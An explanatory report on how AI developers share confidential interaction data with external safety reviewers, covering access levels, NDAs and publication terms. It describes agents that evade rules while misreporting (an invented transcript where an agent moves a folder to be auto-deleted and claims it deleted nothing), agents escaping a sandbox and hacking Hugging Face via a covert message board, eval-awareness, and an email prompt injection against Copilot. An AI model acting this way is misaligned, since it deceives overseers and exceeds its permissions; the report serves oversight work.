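# Sharing confidential AI interaction data with external safety reviewers

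## What interaction data is, who reviews it and why it is kept confidential

Developers of AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep interaction data, which are records of the requests their systems receive, the answers the systems give and the actions they take. These records are the main evidence for many claims about safety. If a company states that its chatbot responds well to people in distress, or that its software agents leave the company's own servers alone, the way to check is to read the records of what they did.

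An external reviewer is a person or body outside the developer that examines its models, records or safety claims. Such reviewers usually see interaction data only after signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what they may tell others about it. The public then has to judge their findings without seeing the evidence. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, reviewers get access through custom contracts whose terms rarely become public, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

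### The records

The most familiar records are what users typed into a chatbot and what it replied. Only these records show how a system responds to real people with real problems, and they also contain whatever those people confided to it.

Developers also run their own systems as agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing commands to a computer. An agent inside an AI company may write code, start experiments or repair a server. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or one agent run, including any commands. User conversations and internal agent transcripts are together commonly called deployment data, since both come from real use.

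Evaluators produce the remaining records themselves by giving a model tasks and saving what it does. These test transcripts are the easiest records to share because they involve no customers and the evaluator wrote the prompts. They are also weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a model that behaves well in tests may have recognised that it was being tested. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) mention this problem of models becoming "eval-aware" in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

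The invented example below shows an agent run inside a company, split into its parts.

| Part | Content | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The results disk is full. Free at least 200 GB without deleting any results. | The task and its limits |
| Raw chain of thought | The folder run-418 takes up 240 GB and nobody has opened it for two months. I may not delete results. If I move it to the temporary disk, tonight's cleanup will delete it for me. | What the model expected to happen |
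| Command | `mv /results/run-418 /tmp/` | What the agent did |
| Command output | No errors. Free space on the results disk: 251 GB. | Whether the action worked |
| Final answer | Done. I freed 240 GB by moving an unused folder and deleted no results. | What the agent told its user |

Someone who reads only the prompt and the final answer sees a finished job. The command shows an odd choice of destination, which could be an innocent mistake. Only the raw chain of thought, the model's unedited written reasoning, shows that the agent expected the folder to disappear. Developers usually hide this reasoning from the public or summarise it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave several outside organisations direct access to raw chains of thought, because some scheming and deliberate underperformance on tests might not be visible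 anywhere else. A model can act on considerations that it never writes down, so incriminating reasoning is stronger evidence of misconduct than clean reasoning is of its absence.

### The reviewers and their money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It is funded mainly by donations, some of them from the British government's AI Security Institute, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million raised over six months, so it has little need for fees from developers, though it still needs their permission.

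Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. It advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic and works with governments. Its early funding was philanthropic. The foundation Open Philanthropy had granted it over $9.4 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Redwood Research* page.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals of its own), takes the opposite view of fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries, and asks its clients to pay the market rate. Under the same norms, Apollo may not accept fees that depend on the result, or side grants or investments from a company it is evaluating, and staff with a financial interest in that company must step aside. In January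 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public mission. It was also building a product arm to sell tools for monitoring agents, aimed first at companies at the frontier of developing or using them, so Apollo could end up evaluating a developer that is also its customer. Apollo's answer to the wider worry about its mission is to reserve board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders.

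Some testers are commercial suppliers, such as Irregular, a security firm that OpenAI uses for cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models, though some decline it. It also said that compensation never depends on the findings. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a firm that wants another contract still has a reason to keep its client happy.

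Government institutes avoid the fee but depend on their governments instead. OpenAI lists work with the British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is part of the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), carried by PBS News, that the American centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

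Academics and other individual researchers more often apply for access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, for instance, invited safety and security researchers to apply to use its next models before release. Developers also recruit specialists for narrow tasks. OpenAI had biology experts test their own scenarios on a model that refuses nothing, then score how much it would help a novice.

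*Frontier AI Auditing* reserves the term "auditing" for rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with continuing evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Most external review doesn't meet this definition. According to the paper, most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products.

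The records a reviewer needs depend on the purpose of the review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between confirming the developer's own tests, running new tests with other methods, and providing expertise the developer lacks. A reviewer needs the developer's transcripts to confirm its tests, but new tests produce their own transcripts. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing its records of worst-case tests instead of repeating the tests, because few organizations outside the large companies could have run them. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response and explained why it rejected some recommendations.

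*OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, September 2026) reported that the heads of both companies would welcome evaluators working inside them, and that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for this. Apollo Research argued the same month that meaningful testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

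### Why developers keep the records secret

User privacy is the strongest reason to keep interaction data confidential, and it applies mainly to user conversations. It also applies to internal agent transcripts that contain staff messages or customers' files, but hardly to tests with invented prompts. Because this privacy belongs to people outside the negotiation between developer and reviewer, the developer cannot simply waive it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that even a private transfer of training data drawn from users may face opposition under EU data protection law. Sharing stored conversations raises the same difficulty.

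Internal agent transcripts raise the most concern about trade secrets because they can contain unreleased code and the design of the next experiment. Raw chains of thought are sensitive in all three kinds of record. Goyal and colleagues note that even with ordinary access to a model, outsiders can distil it, meaning they can train a rival on its outputs. Full reasoning gives the rival more to train on than answers alone. Test transcripts are commercially sensitive mainly while the model is unreleased, because they reveal that it exists and what it can do.

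Some records contain dangerous information. A transcript from a biology or cybersecurity test may include working instructions, especially when the developer has switched off the model's safeguards so testers can measure its underlying ability. A user conversation may contain a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards), and an agent transcript may reveal a weakness in the company's security. Reviewers largely share this concern. Apollo Research, for example, removes sensitive information from its publications under its own policy.

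A developer can have a reputational motive for withholding any kind of record. Bucknall and colleagues list reputational harm alongside misuse as reasons developers restrict models without safeguards, and note that secrecy about training data can also shield a company from copyright claims. Protecting reputation is the weakest of the four justifications, because embarrassing transcripts are often the ones that bear on safety. It is also hard to detect, since a developer can give one of the better reasons instead. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets. That concern may well be sincere, but someone reading a report with material removed cannot tell whether the material described a training method or was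 merely embarrassing.

### What reviewers keep from developers

Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have secrets too, and they define the conflict using sets. Let $P_M$ be the information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information the evaluator needs from the owner. A privacy problem exists when the two overlap, $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$. Let $P_E$ be the information the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and $R_M$ the information the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual if these sets also overlap, $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$.

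Test questions usually make up $P_E$. If they get into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. A developer that knows only the scoring method can still tune its model to the score. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position. An AI developer would not need such software, since it generally knows when a test is under way and controls the system throughout.

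Developers want assurance that evaluators stay within agreed bounds and handle secrets safely. The obvious way to get it is to monitor the evaluators' work, but this exposes the test questions. Most outside tests run through the developer's servers, so the developer could record every prompt unless it has agreed to zero data retention, under which it stores neither prompts nor answers. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one.

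There is a case for evaluators telling developers more about their methods. After one early evaluation, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers know their models best, but they would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then spend some effort rediscovering what the developer already knew. That seems the better choice for a review meant to be independent.

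METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model wrote. This limits leaks, but it also prevents most of METR's staff from checking a colleague's reading of a transcript.

### Three restrictions that are easy to confuse

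Suppose a reviewer has read 500 confidential transcripts and wants to publish the sentence "In 12 of 500 runs the agent altered its own logs, and the company's monitoring is careless." An NDA would probably bar the figures, because they come from confidential records. It would still let the reviewer call the monitoring careless based on public facts.

Publication approval is a developer's contractual right to approve or block a reviewer's text before publication. It covers the whole text, including sentences that contain no secrets. A non-disparagement clause is a reviewer's promise not to criticise the developer. Calling the developer "careless" would break that promise, even if the reviewer based the criticism entirely on newspaper reports.

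OpenAI's assessors sign NDAs, and the company separately reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking for accuracy can catch mistakes, but it also gives the developer a say in how the reviewer interprets the evidence. OpenAI names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review, so the requirement is not a ban on publication. Readers cannot tell from those reports what the assessors changed or removed to get approval, or whether other texts failed to get it.

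Reviewers sometimes limit their own public comments, which can look from outside like the effect of a non-disparagement clause. METR tells its staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information, and to say that they are doing so. Staff may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. They should avoid declaring that no company has a model close to some ability, since listeners could infer what METR has seen in private. Unlike a non-disparagement clause, this rule allows criticism, and METR wrote it and can change it.

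### The early pilots

In 2023 ARC Evals, which became METR that December, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Many people took this for an audit, and METR asked them not to in a note titled *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, online by May 2024. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all done under NDA, so METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it had found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform a decision to release a model.

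The testers' access was also limited. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 documentation, which METR quoted, that they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. Even if the testers had been free to publish, their findings would have described a weaker model than the one the public received. METR has since had deeper access. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks looking for ways to defeat Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and later spent three weeks doing the same with OpenAI's.

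## Deciding which questions to ask and which records they require

A reviewer who asks a developer for "all relevant transcripts" leaves the developer to decide what is relevant. It is better to choose the question first, because the reviewer can then work out which records could answer it and notice if any are missing.

The transcript of the invented agent that moved the folder run-418 shows what that agent did and what it expected to happen, but not whether other agents at the company do the same. To find that out, a reviewer needs the runs of other agents that encountered a full disk, including the ones that behaved well, because the bad runs alone don't show how common the behaviour is.

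| Question | Records that could answer it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The complete transcript, with commands and their output | The final answer may omit or misdescribe a step |
| Did someone else's text mislead it? | Every email, web page and file the agent read | The user's prompt may be harmless |
| Why did it act that way? | Raw chain of thought, plus reruns of the model under changed conditions | The written reasoning may be incomplete |
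| Does the incident belong to a pattern? | Transcripts from other dates, tasks and models | Records of one incident cover only that incident |
| How often does it happen in ordinary use? | A random sample of deployment data, and the total it came from | Flagged cases give no rate |
| Did training cause it? | Transcripts from training, searches of the training data, earlier versions of the model | The finished model reveals the result without the cause |
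| Would the company have noticed? | Monitoring alerts, and the bad runs that raised none | Alerts alone cover only the monitor's successes |

The question about misleading text addresses a real weakness. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how testers, without the user's knowledge, extracted sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by hiding instructions in an email that it read. A reviewer who had only the user's side of the conversation would have found nothing wrong.

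Starting from the question also keeps the request small, which matters when the records contain customers' confidential information or unreleased code. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against auditing whatever is easiest to read instead of whatever carries the most risk, and starting from the question helps prevent that mistake. A developer with a well-organized archive of test transcripts will probably offer it, and a reviewer who begins with the archive will end up asking about tests, even if the larger risks are elsewhere.

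Reviewers cannot foresee every question, and the first transcripts usually raise new ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors be free to adjust their scope as issues emerge. An agreement that fixes the questions therefore needs a way to add more.

In June 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which gives its views on the information that lets outsiders see frontier AI risk. METR's later proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, starts from questions about the AI systems a developer uses internally. These include what the developer's internal incidents reveal and whether training may have suppressed evidence of something worse, whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

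These questions require more than interaction data. If training penalised visible misbehaviour, clean transcripts might mean that the model had learned to hide it, so the reviewer also needs to know what the training rewarded. The speed of AI research is even harder to judge from transcripts, so the reviewer needs figures on experiments, computing budgets and results over time.

### What to ask after an incident

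In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. On July 28, METR published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which covers the questions to answer, the access researchers need and how to share findings. A propensity here is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, as opposed to its ability to do so.

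The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely.

Some of METR's questions concern the behaviour: which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were running, and how the models' reasoning changed along the way. Investigators should find out whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. METR's other questions concern causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause.

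To answer them, METR asks for four kinds of access:

- **Running the models.** Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.
- **Complete transcripts or environments.** These let investigators reconstruct what happened.
- **Staff interviews.** Employees may be able to explain decisions that no log contains.
- **Searches of training data.** Investigators would give a language model written instructions for spotting similar incidents and run it over the data to count them.

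For the most thorough investigations, METR adds ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes. These tests can require retraining a model, which makes them a much larger request than transcripts.

Running the models matters because reviewers cannot answer some of these questions from any existing record. A transcript shows only one course of events, so it cannot show what the agent would have done if, say, the stakes had been higher, and it may not show the agent's motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not prove a model is misaligned, and notes that researchers who looked closely at concerning behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

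*Model Incrimination* describes a method for telling the difference, developed on six test environments in which models behave in concerning ways. Investigators read the chain of thought for hypotheses about the motive, then test them by changing the environment. They can't look up the true motive, so they rely on separate experiments that support the same conclusion. For the folder run-418, the hypothesis would be that the agent chose the temporary disk because the nightly cleanup would delete the folder. An investigator could switch off the cleanup, offer a second disk with the same free space, and run the task many times. If the agent still preferred the temporary disk, it probably hadn't chosen that disk to get rid of the folder.

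An investigator needs records from elsewhere to tell whether an incident belongs to a pattern. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, drew on models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents make it hard to treat the Hugging Face attack as a freak event. However, the investigator can't calculate how often such incidents happen without also knowing how many runs went well.

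Such a collection should also include failed attempts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points to aviation and other safety-critical fields, where reporting systems collect near-misses as well as accidents, which helps investigators both examine individual incidents and look for patterns. When an agent tries to break out and fails, there is no victim to report it, so the company's own logs may be the only record.

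METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would allow a narrower one first, so that the public and other parties get basic facts sooner. That is a reasonable compromise as long as the full investigation follows.

### Access to the model and information about it

Developers sometimes describe a reviewer's access as "deep" without saying in what respect. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about the model, and treats the time available as another dimension.

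Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the raw chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets evaluators fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model's internal calculations.

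Information about the model falls into four groups: its training data, the settings of the deployed system, the developer's own tests, and its safeguards. For each, Charnock and colleagues describe a minimal, a substantial and a comprehensive level of disclosure. For the developer's own tests, minimal disclosure gives evaluators only assertions, such as yes-or-no answers. Substantial disclosure adds the methods and sample sizes, and only comprehensive disclosure includes the test transcripts.

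A written assurance is a developer's statement of a fact that the reviewer cannot check. For example, OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An assurance carries some weight because the company could be embarrassed later if it proved false, but it is much weaker evidence than the results themselves.

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Evaluators with only black-box access would find a backdoor very hard to detect, even with the full training data. Too little time makes every other kind of access less useful, because evaluators can hardly use a large set of documents in a week. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations,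 but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less.

Charnock and colleagues combine these dimensions into three access levels. The lowest, AL1, pairs black-box access with mostly minimal information. AL2 adds grey-box access and more detail about the developer's tests, and AL3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies today.

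The taxonomy is for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and none of its four groups of information includes deployment data. An evaluator with AL3 access could inspect every internal calculation and read every test transcript without seeing the model's responses to customers or its actions on the company's own servers. Anyone reviewing real use who needs those records has to request them specifically.

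### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* starts with how confident the public should be in a conclusion and then determines the access required. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the whole company as well as its models, and each requires more non-public information than the one below.

| Level | Duration | Main non-public information | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
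| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, chains of thought, an overview of safeguards, written statements by the company | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, parts of the training data, records of computing use, past incidents and decisions, interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
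| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, continuous access to internal safety communications | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, model weights, short-notice inspections of sites and staff | Evasion methods unknown to the auditors |

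For interaction data, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors can run the model themselves, but they trust the company's account of most other things. At AAL-2, they see samples of its logs and rerun some of its tests, so they can detect a company that reported only its favourable results. They still assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deliberate deception.

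*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimated in January 2026, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible at the time. The paper projected that, even with heavy investment, AAL-3 would not be feasible before early 2027 or AAL-4 before late 2027.

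The Frontier Model Forum supports deep access in fewer cases, because it ties each outside assessment to a specific purpose, and many of these purposes require little access. For instance, a biologist judging whether a model's answers would help a novice mainly needs the answers.

Tying access to a defined purpose works well when the company has made a specific claim and the reviewer only has to check it, but badly for problems the company has not noticed or would prefer not to raise, because nobody will have defined a purpose that covers them. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system, process or decision, which solves that problem but exposes nearly all the company's secrets. For most reviews today, a sensible compromise is to keep access tied to questions but let the reviewer write them.

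### How many records are enough

A question about frequency needs a sample, and rare behaviour needs a large one. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. If $p$ is the rate and a reviewer draws $n$ conversations at random, the chance that none of them contains the behaviour is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Setting this to at least 95% and solving for $n$ gives

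$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, $n$ is 29,956, or about 30,000 conversations. A reviewer who reads only 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing a case. Because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, $n \approx 3/p$ for rare behaviour.

A sample with no cases therefore does not rule the behaviour out. If 30,000 random conversations contain none, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could still produce up to about 100 cases daily. A reviewer who wants to compare several cases needs a larger sample. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a 95% chance of finding at least five cases requires about 91,500 conversations.

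Few reviewers can read that many records, so they would probably have a language model sort them first. If the model misses one case in five, the required sample rises to about 37,400. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, people will have to read roughly 370 false alarms along with about three real cases.

The calculation depends on every conversation having the same chance of selection, and it fails if the developer chooses the sample. For example, a million conversations might include 100 that contain the behaviour, with 90 of those among the very long conversations that make up 5% of the total. The developer leaves out the long conversations, perhaps only because they are awkward to export, and supplies 30,000 random ones from the rest. Only 10 cases remain among those 950,000 conversations, so the reviewer's chance of seeing at least one falls from 95% to about 27%.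 If the developer removes every case, the chance is zero however large the sample. A single week's records have a similar weakness, because the behaviour may have started later or stopped after an update.

Reviewers can't use selected records to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but these records are still useful for other questions. A few hundred conversations that the company's own monitors flagged may be the quickest way to establish that a behaviour exists and what it looks like.

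*Frontier AI Auditing* lists random sampling of logs as one of its safeguards against selective disclosure. In a simple version, the developer numbers all its records and the reviewer picks numbers at random. The developer then knows which records it must hand over but doesn't choose them. This protects against selective disclosure only if the numbered list is complete, which the reviewer has to verify separately.

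### When the scope is too narrow

A report can be accurate and still leave the main safety question unanswered. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "portfolio blindness" for one version of this, in which auditors find that a company's flagship product is well controlled but don't examine an internal model with wider permissions. Another is configuration drift, in which the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the system in use.

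METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had a narrow scope. It examined how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. According to Redwood Research, whose researcher took part, the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, and virtually all the data came from July 7 to 13. OpenAI reported that agents in training had already turned to such boards in May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13, but both were out of scope. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did that week, but they could not answer the question METR had raised in July about how training had produced the behaviour.

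The choice of model version can narrow a review in the same way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests might accurately assess the public product but miss the risks inside the company.

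Sometimes the reviewer sees no interaction data. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it announced deeper access for outside evaluators, which *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes as comparable to an employee's. A review like this can find weak reasoning or missing evidence in the company's argument, but it can't establish whether the underlying transcripts support that argument. Jurkovic and colleagues state this limitation at the top of their review and call the work "relatively lightweight".

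## Writing the non-disclosure and publication terms

A reviewer signs the non-disclosure and publication terms before reading any records, so both sides have to agree on what the reviewer may publish before they know what the review will find. The reviewer also has the most bargaining power before signing. A developer that wants an outside review may give way on wording to get one, but it has little reason to loosen the terms after an embarrassing discovery.

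### OpenAI's contract excerpts

Developers rarely publish these contracts, but OpenAI included three passages from its agreements with outside assessors in the appendix to its November 2025 post on external testing. OpenAI calls the passages illustrative, and they appear to come from more than one agreement. Two call the reviewer "Supplier". One of these defines confidential information (the definition excerpt), and the other covers research publications (the publication excerpt). The remaining passage refers to a "Researcher" and lists several exceptions to confidentiality (the researcher excerpt). A reviewer who signed the supplier wording can't assume that the researcher exceptions apply.

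Under the definition excerpt, anything the reviewer learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or customers while doing the work is confidential, which is ordinary. But the definition also covers the reviewer's own work product, so scores, notes and conclusions count as OpenAI's confidential information even when they reveal nothing about the company's technology.

The agreement's terms are also confidential, so the reviewer needs OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI could have blocked the report. Publishing the excerpts has helped, since public information is exempt, but readers still don't know which wording a particular reviewer signed.

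The same excerpt allows the reviewer to use confidential information only to perform the services, a restriction separate from the duty to keep it secret. A reviewer might learn from OpenAI's transcripts that agents hide their actions in a way nobody has described before. The reviewer could breach the agreement by using that knowledge to design a test for another company, even without telling anyone where the idea came from.

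The publication excerpt extends confidentiality to unreleased models, their outputs, and any work product the reviewer "created or discovered" by using them. The test is whether OpenAI has released the model by the reviewer's proposed publication date, so a transcript can lose this protection when the model comes out. However, the wording covers individual versions and snapshots (copies of a model saved during its development), so the release of a closely related version doesn't end the protection.

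Under the definition excerpt, the reviewer may still disclose information that has become public through no fault of its own, that it rightfully had already, or that it rightfully got from someone else. The reviewer has to prove prior possession, so it should keep dated copies of its tests and hypotheses from before it received access. The researcher excerpt adds an exception for independent development, but only by people who have had no access to the confidential information. In a four-person team where everyone has read the transcripts, nobody can use this exception. A larger organisation could keep a few staff away from the records and have them repeat the work.

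The publication excerpt also suggests who owns the results. Depending on the agreement, the reviewer "retains" the right to use its work product for research, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. OpenAI can only license back something it owns, so reviewers should have the contract exclude from the work product any test questions they wrote beforehand. Otherwise, they could lose control of the material they most want to keep from the developer.

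#### Approval before publication

Under the publication excerpt, the reviewer may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and discloses no confidential information without advance written permission. The reviewer must also submit the work for OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure, even if it contains no confidential information.

The excerpt lists no grounds for refusal and sets no deadline for OpenAI to answer. If OpenAI doesn't reply, the reviewer can't publish. The words "publication or disclosure" could also cover a conference talk or a draft the reviewer sends to a colleague for comments. The ban on commercial use could be awkward for a company such as Apollo Research, whose published evaluations may also help it find customers.

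The researcher excerpt is more permissive. A researcher can publish information with written approval, or can include it in a noncommercial research publication without approval if it results from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available.

#### The two-year limit and court orders

Under the researcher excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, broadly, commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer could argue that raw chains of thought or details of an unreleased model qualify.

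A reviewer who publishes after two years may be sued for misjudging what is a trade secret. Asking the developer to mark trade secrets when it hands them over would reduce that risk, though a cautious developer might mark everything. Even when the time limit works as intended, the finding will probably concern a model that its developer has replaced several times. The two supplier excerpts contain no time limit.

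The researcher excerpt also permits disclosures that the law or a court order requires. The reviewer must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence, and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception helps a reviewer whom a court orders to hand over transcripts, but not one who discovers a serious danger and wants to warn a regulator, unless some law requires the warning.

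### A problem in a snapshot that nobody releases

On March 10, 2027, a reviewer tests an early snapshot of a model and finds that it deletes its own logs after making a mistake. The developer never releases that snapshot, but releases a later version on June 1. On June 5 the reviewer repeats the test through an ordinary customer account and sees the same behaviour. What the reviewer may publish depends on which of the three excerpts is in the contract.

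| Wording | Result from the snapshot | Result from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Definition excerpt | Confidential as the reviewer's work product, with no end date | Confidential if the retest counts as work under the agreement |
| Publication excerpt | Confidential while the snapshot remains unreleased, unless the developer gives written permission | Needs written approval if the retest counts as work under the agreement |
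| Researcher excerpt | Publishable with written approval, or from March 10, 2029 if it isn't a trade secret | Publishable from June 5, 2027 without approval, in noncommercial research |

The excerpts don't define work product, so it is unclear whether a retest from an ordinary account is work under the agreement in the supplier wording. Because the publication excerpt uses the word "discovered", the prompt that triggers the deletion may itself be confidential if the reviewer first found it by using the snapshot, even though anyone could now type it into the public model. One sentence in the contract would settle both points by excluding any test run on a public model from an ordinary account, whatever gave the reviewer the idea for it.

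Even the researcher excerpt limits what the reviewer can publish in June. The reviewer may report that the public model deletes its logs, but needs approval to add that the snapshot did so in March. Without approval, readers would learn about the fault but not that it existed 12 weeks before the release, when the developer could still have fixed it.

If the retest finds nothing, the reviewer cannot publish anything without approval until 2029. The developer may have fixed the problem, or the behaviour may only have become harder to trigger. Either would be useful to know, so a contract could let the reviewer describe a problem in an unreleased snapshot once the developer releases any later version of the same model.

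### What developers report about publication

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety twice a year and asks them, among other things, what their outside evaluators may publish. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* appeared in July 2026 and covers evidence up to June 3. The table compares it with the December 2025 edition.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
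|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free publication of tests that evaluators run independently on the released model; company approval for findings from before release; company summaries and agreed excerpts | The same, but some findings stay internal |
| Anthropic | Publication after company review and possible redaction; company summaries | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Company staff wrote the reports | Company summaries only |
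| Meta | No information | Terms not specified; the company summarised findings in its own report |
| xAI | Publication after company review and possible redaction | No information |
| Z.ai | Free publication after the model's release | No external testing before release |

DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud gave no information in either edition, nor did Mistral, which the institute added in 2026.

The freedom to publish that OpenAI gives evaluators after release covers only tests they run independently on the deployed model, as in the June retest. This matches the researcher excerpt. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards (the safety reports it issues with new models), and Google DeepMind has the final say over its model cards. A company's summary may be accurate, but readers can't compare it with what the evaluator wrote.

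Sometimes the evaluator, rather than the developer, wants secrecy. OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators prefer not to share their full findings publicly, and gave some testing by the American and British government institutes as an example.

Under the most independent option in the survey, a company promises in advance to reproduce the evaluator's own report in the model card without redactions. Of the three companies with published answers in an earlier survey, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) released in July 2025, only Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) selected this option. Zhipu was describing tests it intended to arrange with organisations it declined to name. No company selected the option in 2026.

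These are the companies' own answers, which are hard to check against the contracts. If an agreement's terms are confidential, a reviewer who notices a mistake in a company's answer can't publicly correct it without permission.

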